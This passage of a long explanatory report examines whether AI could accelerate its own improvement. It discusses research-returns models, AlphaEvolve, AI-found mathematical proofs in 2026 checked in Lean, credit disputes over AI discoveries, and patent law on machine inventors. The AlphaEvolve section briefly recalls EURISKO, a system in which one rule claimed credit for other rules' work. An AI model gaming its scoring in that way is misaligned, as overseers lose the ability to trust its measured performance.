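Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but most of the ranges run from below 1 to above it, and the difference matters a great deal. Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, used values between 1.2 and 1.9. They calculated that AI progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation, assuming that r stays constant and nothing else slows progress.

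Training time is one of several things that might limit how fast machines could improve their successors. Training a leading model can take three months or more. If that time didn't shrink, and each generation had to be trained from scratch before it could design the next, there could be at most four generations a year, however fast the machines worked. Eth and Davidson reply in the summary of their paper that better algorithms have made training more efficient and could continue to do so. Chan and colleagues add that developers can keep improving a model after its main training, but say it is unclear how far either method can go.

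Experiments also use computing, and the evidence on whether this would hold back machine research is mixed. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, a measure of how easily research labour can replace computing, at AI companies. In their main model labour replaces computing easily, so a software explosion could go ahead. When they assumed that experiments must grow along with the largest models, σ fell to about zero, which means that adding research labour without adding chips would achieve almost nothing. Which model is right depends on whether small experiments can show what will work at full size, and Whitfill and Wu's data could not settle that.

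Tadepalli objects to the equation because it treats research effort as a single quantity. If that were right, enough first-year students would do better AI research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates efficiency, the amount of research that a unit of computing does on tasks machines can already handle, from capability, the share of tasks they can handle. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, research is slowed by the tasks that people still have to do. Improving capability alone spreads the same number of machine researchers over more and more tasks.

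Nobody has a full list of the tasks in AI research, so Tadepalli estimated capability from the length of the tasks that models can complete, which the evaluation group METR tracks. By his estimate, each doubling of that length lets machines take over about 60 per cent of the work still left to people. An explosion requires his measure of returns to exceed 1 for both capability and efficiency. It is 3.45 for capability and, as the table shows, 1.07 for efficiency. When he varied all the inputs within their plausible ranges, 49 per cent of the combinations produced an explosion.

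He warns that the 49 per cent figure is not a probability, because it depends on the ranges he chose. He also left out the need for computing for training and experiments, which could prevent an explosion even in the 49 per cent. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the combinations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth.

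### Fifteen per cent, or seven

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote Good's "unquestionably" and disagree with it. They multiply three quantities in their own test: the returns to research, the extra research from a more capable model, and the extra capability from more efficient software. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1.

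Cunningham and colleagues put the returns to research at 1, because software efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. They put the link from efficiency to capability at 6.5, measured on an index of model ability kept by the research group Epoch AI. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point on the index must therefore make AI research at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent, more productive. From what engineers report about working with AI, they estimate that the gain has been around 9 per cent a point since coding agents appeared. They conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

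The gap between the 9 per cent estimate and the 15 per cent threshold is uncertain. Published estimates of the yearly gain in software efficiency range from 1.5-fold, for training small models, to tenfold. A tenfold gain would put the returns to research at about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, which would mean the loop is already self-sustaining. But if research effort has been growing fivefold a year, the threshold is above 22 per cent. That growth is possible, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The 9 per cent estimate also depends on people's impressions of their own productivity.

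AI companies could supply much of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures on how much of a company's research budget goes on running AI systems as researchers, rather than training models or paying staff. As a cheap substitute for a full experiment, they suggest asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the people, with twice the computing, and with both.

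Even AI that speeds up its own improvement might not make human invention obsolete. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Software is unusually easy for machines to improve because a computer can check immediately whether a program runs faster. An AI company might therefore see its algorithms improve explosively while a windshield wiper manufacturer still has to wait for winter to test its rubber. The improvement in algorithms could also stall after a while, because code that already uses half of a chip's power can become at most twice as fast, however capable the AI that rewrites it.

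## AI systems that prove, design and discover, and who is credited

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov and colleagues, 2025) described a Google DeepMind system that had sped up part of the code used to train Gemini, Google's main family of language models. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it was helping to make its own successor. Engineers chose the task and decided whether to use the result.

### AlphaEvolve and the people who write its scores

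AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, each encoding a possible solution to a problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that a language model rewrites some of the better programs. An evaluator, usually provided by the user, scores the new versions, and the process repeats. John Koza's circuits evolved in much the same way, but his computer altered its recipes at random, whereas a language model proposes changes that a programmer might think of.

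AlphaEvolve wrote code that divides Gemini's large matrix multiplications into pieces that suit the chip. The code ran 23 per cent faster on average than the engineers' version, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. These figures imply that the engineers' version had taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing capacity. These savings are worth a great deal to Google, but a 1 per cent cut in training time is far too small to amount to an intelligence explosion. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI systems for science, lists circuit design among AlphaEvolve's other uses.

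Its best-known mathematical result is a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The method taught in schools takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice multiplies four-by-four matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. Nobody had improved on 49 for complex matrices with a method of this kind in 56 years. Anyone can check the new method by multiplying it out.

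The mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from several areas. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 of them, equalled it on 36 and fell short on the rest. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of these results with a few months' work. But no expert works in all those areas. The team also found that the system did better when they encouraged it with phrases like "You can do this", and they do not know why.

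*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians used AlphaEvolve, reports that they still spent many months finding hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring so that the system would produce valid solutions. EURISKO had shown the need for careful scoring in the 1980s, when one of its rules began receiving credit for other rules' work.

### Four old problems, May to December 2026

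AlphaEvolve needs a score that rises as a solution improves, and a partial proof usually can't be scored that way. The language models of 2026 instead write whole proofs, and a separate program, usually Lean, often checks them. Lean is a programming language for writing out every step of a proof so that a small program called a kernel can confirm that each step follows from the ones before.

| Result in 2026 | Who chose the problem | Who found the answer | Who checked it |
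|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-distance conjecture, disproved in May | Paul Erdős posed it in 1946; OpenAI included it in a test | An OpenAI model | Outside mathematicians |
| Local smoothing conjecture, proved in October | Christopher Sogge posed it in 1991; OpenAI took it up | OpenAI models | Lean |
| Riemann hypothesis, proved in November | Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859; Levent Alpöge took it up | Alpöge and Claude | Lean, with dozens of people repeating the check |
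| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, disproved in December | Topologists posed it decades ago; OpenAI took it up | An OpenAI model | Lean, for the main result |

Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that this maximum grows barely faster than n. OpenAI was testing a model on a collection of his problems when the model disproved the conjecture. Its developers had not trained it specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem. The outside mathematicians who checked the proof also wrote a companion paper explaining it.

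OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August, and on 6 October the company released 722 papers at once. It had given an internal model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on AI in mathematics, put the number of proofs at 377 and called them a deluge. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* explains that a group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study advised the company on the release. Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) reports that mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

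The local smoothing conjecture limits how sharply waves can focus on average over time, though a wave may still form a high peak at one moment. It implies, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room one needs to turn a needle. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl settled the three-dimensional case of Kakeya only in 2025. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), OpenAI dates the proof of local smoothing to 18 October and a version in Lean, which a computer can check, to the next day. Thomas Hales and a large team needed more than ten years to put his proof of Kepler's sphere-packing conjecture into computer-checkable form.

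### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A smooth formula estimates how many primes there are below any number x, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is never wrong by much more than the square root of x. Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, conjecturing that its important zeros all lie on a single line. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a staff member had asked Claude to take "a real stab" at the problem. Claude failed, but it raised the proportion of these zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent.

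Alpöge, a mathematician who works at Anthropic, had wanted to solve the problem since he was a student. He started from a simpler version in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers, and which mathematicians solved long ago. One solution, by Sergei Stepanov, limits the number of solutions to an equation by building a polynomial that is zero at every one of them, many times over. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats. If it is zero m times over at each of N solutions, then

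N × m ≤ d, so N ≤ d ÷ m

The limit gets tighter as each zero repeats more often. Mathematicians detect repeats by differentiating the polynomial, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. As a substitute, Alpöge and Claude used a chain of theta lifts, which carry a function from one highly symmetrical setting to another. Each lift takes the place of one repeat. For primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. Alpöge said that he chose the direction and that Claude was far ahead of him by the end.

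*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Quanta's Konstantin Kakaes contrasted Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) devotes a section to how much Alpöge mattered. Claude's failure in August suggests that he mattered a good deal, but the model may also have improved since then. Settling the question would require giving the same model the same problem with a different mathematician, or with none.

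Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean and no paper, because the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day people who maintain Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
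2. The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent programs compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including two that come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

Machines did nearly all of this, but people had to do the first check. A proof checker's kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, so someone who knows what the Riemann hypothesis means has to read the formal statement, which is only a few lines long.

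People also use AI to check human work. On the same day, according to Torres, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had been working on the hypothesis without AI. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in the draft.

### A sphere that is only continuously a sphere

Topologists treat two spaces as the same if a reversible continuous map connects them. A stricter test requires the map and its reverse to be smooth. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with the function y = x³, which is smooth and reversible. Its reverse, the cube root, rises vertically at zero, so it has no slope there. The smooth Poincaré conjecture was that any space that is the same as the four-dimensional sphere by the first test is also the same by the stricter one.

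One exception is enough to disprove the conjecture, but proving that a space is an exception means ruling out every possible smooth map between it and the sphere. Mathematicians do this with an invariant, which they compute for each space and which is the same for both whenever a smooth map exists. Topologists had known of candidate exceptions for over thirty years when Freedman, Gompf and colleagues (2010), in *Man and machine thinking about the smooth 4-dimensional Poincaré conjecture*, tried an invariant based on Khovanov homology, a way of distinguishing knots. Kim Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich later used Khovanov homology to build invariants of four-dimensional spaces, which they called lasagna modules. *Khovanov homology and exotic 4-manifolds* then used these modules to distinguish two spaces that match continuously but not smoothly, though neither was a sphere.

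OpenAI's model completed the work on 4 December, in six papers. The lead paper uses lasagna modules, while the Lean proof counts objects called monopoles to establish that one exotic sphere exists. GeekRadar notes that the Lean proof does not cover the papers' further result, that there are infinitely many. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, was delighted to see the modules used and immediately began a Lean version of the argument that relies on them. Morrison invited other mathematicians to use their own AIs to work on the gaps.

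The model found the proof, but people had invented the tool that the lead paper uses. Alpöge and Claude likewise adapted Stepanov's method and worked with theta lifts, both invented by people. This does not diminish the proofs, since mathematicians also use other people's tools. Inventing a concept that others later find useful is a strong candidate for something machines have not yet been seen to do, though nobody can tell how useful a concept from 2026 will be until mathematicians, or machines, have had time to use it.

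### Understanding and choosing questions

Many mathematicians value a proof mainly for the understanding it gives them, and a Lean file provides little of that. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, an essay on the website of the computer scientist Henry Yuen, describes reading one of OpenAI's papers in his field. The paper goes through routine preparation at length and introduces its decisive step in section 4 without comment, "as if this were the obvious thing to do". The essay acknowledges that a Lean proof exists but says "that doesn't give me any understanding." Torres quotes a similar view from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks it will take years to extract the ideas from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

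One reply is that machines can also explain proofs. Five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the Lean proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein wrote a guide for human readers with the help of three companies' AI models. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the draft of 22 November as a 265-page derivation of the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen other statements, none of which the draft proves outright. Two days is very little time to write such a guide, so its gaps are not evidence that the proof cannot be explained. Experts have already worked through an AI proof of the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which states that there are no zeros in a strip of fixed width. One mathematician called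 that proof's implications "staggering" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

A machine can explain a proof to people but cannot understand it for them, just as it could not have wanted a clear windshield on Mary Anderson's behalf. People will therefore have work to do as long as they want to understand proofs, but it will be the work of students, who do not have to discover what they learn.

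The other argument is about choosing questions. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, discussed AI in mathematics at the University of California, Los Angeles. According to OpenAI's summary, they thought frontier research still depended on human judgement, creativity and careful goal-setting. A month earlier Anthropic (2026) had commented on First Proof, a set of research questions that mathematicians had put to AI systems, and concluded that testing AI would have to move from solving problems to working out "which problems to solve".

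OpenAI's October release weakens this argument for a reason unrelated to judgement. Choosing a good question matters most when each attempt takes a long time, because a mathematician who picks badly may lose years. A company that can try 4,000 questions doesn't have to choose well among them. People wrote those questions, however, and if machines answer good questions faster than people can pose them, the supply may run out and people or machines will have to pose more. Claude took a small step towards machines posing questions in August, when it was asked about the Riemann hypothesis and made progress on an easier, related question.

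Mathematicians at the start of their careers have less confidence that enough work will remain. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, MIT, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70 per cent said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before the October release, and so before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Worried mathematicians may have been more likely to reply, and people do not always do what they tell a survey they will. Even so, this is better evidence that people might give up inventing than the storytellers of the 1920s had. The people in "The Thought Machine" stopped because life was easy, whereas these mathematicians fear that nobody will employ them.

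### Machines that choose experiments

Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued after the Riemann proof that methods good enough to produce it should work on anything one can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. Yudkowsky noted that a week before the proof, forecasters had expected it in 2035.

Much AI research resembles laboratory work, where the skill lies in deciding which experiment to run next. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure that skill in *TasteVal*. They took eight open-ended AI research tasks and had a fixed coding agent run the experiments, so that they could measure how well a person or model designed the experiments and drew conclusions from them. They compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts, and found that the model used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently, meaning it would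 need about 43 per cent as much to get as far. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

The result matters because limited computing power for experiments is one of the bottlenecks that might hold back an intelligence explosion. A researcher who chooses better experiments needs fewer of them, so better judgement can partly make up for a shortage of chips. The test was demanding because it compared the model with the best expert on each task. But these were individuals, as in Good's definition, while companies do their research in teams. People had also chosen the eight tasks, and efficiency can be measured only on a task whose goal somebody has already made fairly clear.

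Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This is some of the strongest evidence so far that machines are speeding up the design of machines, though a single doubling in pace is not an intelligence explosion.

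Readers cannot check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too. That fear is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on one evaluator's word. METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

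### Disputes over who got there first

OpenAI's biggest result before the October release led to an argument about credit. In September 2026 the company announced that its model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each have a million-dollar prize. The equations describe how fluids move, and the model proved that they can break down. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI started on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. It used about 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars.

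Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working with Alpöge on closely related research. He publicly asked whether OpenAI had learned of its approach from their work and raced ahead with it. OpenAI denied all the allegations, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Others had also laid groundwork. In 2013, Hou and Luo used computer models to find a flow inside a cylinder that might make a simpler set of fluid equations fail, according to Quanta Magazine. A rumour about which direction looks promising can now be more valuable than it used to be, because a rival with 10,000 agents may finish within days of hearing it.

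*On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations*, a note on a Yeshiva University website, compares a passage in one of OpenAI's papers with a similar one in an uncited paper from ten years earlier. The note argues that the older paper must have been in the model's training data, since so little has been written on the subject. The similarity does not prove this, because two people working on a narrow problem may well write similar passages. But a human author who had read the older paper would have had a duty to cite it, and a model usually cannot identify the texts it was trained on.

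In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. Bacteria use CRISPR to defend themselves against viruses by cutting DNA at chosen places, and geneticists have turned it into an editing tool. By early October nobody knew what the new system does.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as the Copenhagen team's unpublished work, which the team had shared with Claude (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). He did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying, and thought a likelier explanation was that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on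 its own?* (The New York Times, 2026) reports Anthropic's response that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot see them.

If Anthropic is right, two groups found the same system independently, which happens often in science and would strengthen the case for crediting the machine. People chose the problem, and perhaps much of the answer, if Mestre is right about the guidance. Publishing the agents' full records, including every instruction they received, would do much to settle the question. In either case, the Copenhagen team found the system but did not publish it, and Anthropic received the attention.

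### DABUS in court

Theorems cannot be patented, so mathematicians argue about credit for them in public, but a court may have to decide who is credited with an invention. From 2018 onwards, the American computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for patents in several countries and named DABUS, a system of neural networks he had built, as the inventor. One application was for a food container with a jagged, fractal wall that makes it easy to grip, and another was for an emergency lamp that flashes in a pattern meant to attract attention. Thaler said that DABUS had produced both ideas and recognised their value, and that he was not the inventor.

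The US patent office refused the applications. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the federal appeals court for patents agreed, because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which in ordinary legal use means a human being. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023. In December of that year, Britain's Supreme Court also held that an inventor must be a human being. It rejected Thaler's further argument that he owned DABUS's inventions because he owned DABUS, as a farmer who owns a cow owns her calf. The court held that this rule applies to physical property and not to inventions.

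Thaler had slightly more success elsewhere. South Africa granted him a patent in 2021, but its patent office does not examine whether an invention qualifies for one. An Australian judge ruled for him the same year, but a higher court reversed the decision in 2022. Germany's highest civil court ruled in 2024 that the inventor must be a person, but let Thaler name himself as the inventor and add that he had prompted DABUS to create the invention.

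None of these courts tested whether DABUS had really worked alone. They assumed that Thaler's account of the facts was true and decided only how the law applied to it. The cases are therefore poor evidence that a machine invented anything, but they exposed a gap in patent law, because most countries recognise no inventor and grant no patent when a machine produces an idea without any human contribution.

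In November 2025 the US patent office withdrew its 2024 guidance on inventions made with AI and issued a revised version. It now treats AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment or a research database. A person must have conceived the invention, which requires a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working thing and not just a general goal or research plan.

The rule gives an odd result when applied to the wiper. Suppose Anderson had told a machine that drivers could not see in the snow, and the machine had designed the blade, the spring and the handle. Under the guidance, she would not be the inventor, even though she had noticed the need. Patent law thus does not count wanting something as part of inventing it.

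The rule also gives people a reason to play down what the machine did. Applicants name the inventors, and examiners usually believe them. Thaler got no American patent because he insisted that he had not had the idea. A less scrupulous applicant could study the machine's design until he understood it, then claim to have conceived it. Patent records may therefore reveal less about machine invention as it becomes more common.

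### Abbott's argument that everything becomes obvious

Ryan Abbott, a law professor who led Thaler's legal team, thinks machines will eventually cause a larger problem for human inventors. *Everything Is Obvious* (2019) starts from the rule that nobody can patent an invention that would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field, an imaginary person who knows the existing work and uses the ordinary tools of the trade. Abbott argues that as inventive machines become ordinary tools, the test should assume that this person uses one, and that it should later measure inventions against the machine itself. An examiner could then ask whether standard machines would reproduce the invention easily enough. As the machines improve, they will reproduce more inventions, until everything is obvious and nobody can patent anything.

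A woman who thought of a new wiper in her garage, without using a machine, would be refused a patent, like everyone else, if a standard machine could have produced the same design. Her invention would be no less clever, but the law would treat it as something anyone could have had by asking a machine. In this legal sense, people could become unable to compete while they still had plenty of useful ideas.

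Abbott does not regard this as a disaster. Patents exist to reward people for the trouble of inventing and for publishing the result, and if machines invent cheaply, there is less trouble to reward. In the meantime, he and Thaler wanted patents for machine inventions to encourage people to build and use inventive machines. These positions are consistent if patents are useful while such machines are rare and less necessary once they are everywhere. But testing can remain expensive. A company that spends a fortune finding out whether a drug is safe may need some protection from rivals, even if any machine could have proposed the molecule.

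It is also unclear how easily a machine must find an invention for it to count as obvious. OpenAI needed 10,000 agents and millions of dollars for the Navier-Stokes problem, and an invention that took that much effort would not seem obvious. The model was also internal and unavailable to others, so it was hardly an ordinary tool of the trade. As long as the best machines are costly or private, Abbott's skilled person would have to use weaker ones, and some human inventions would still pass the test. Examiners would also need to test the machines as they were on the application date, since a later model's training data might include the invention.
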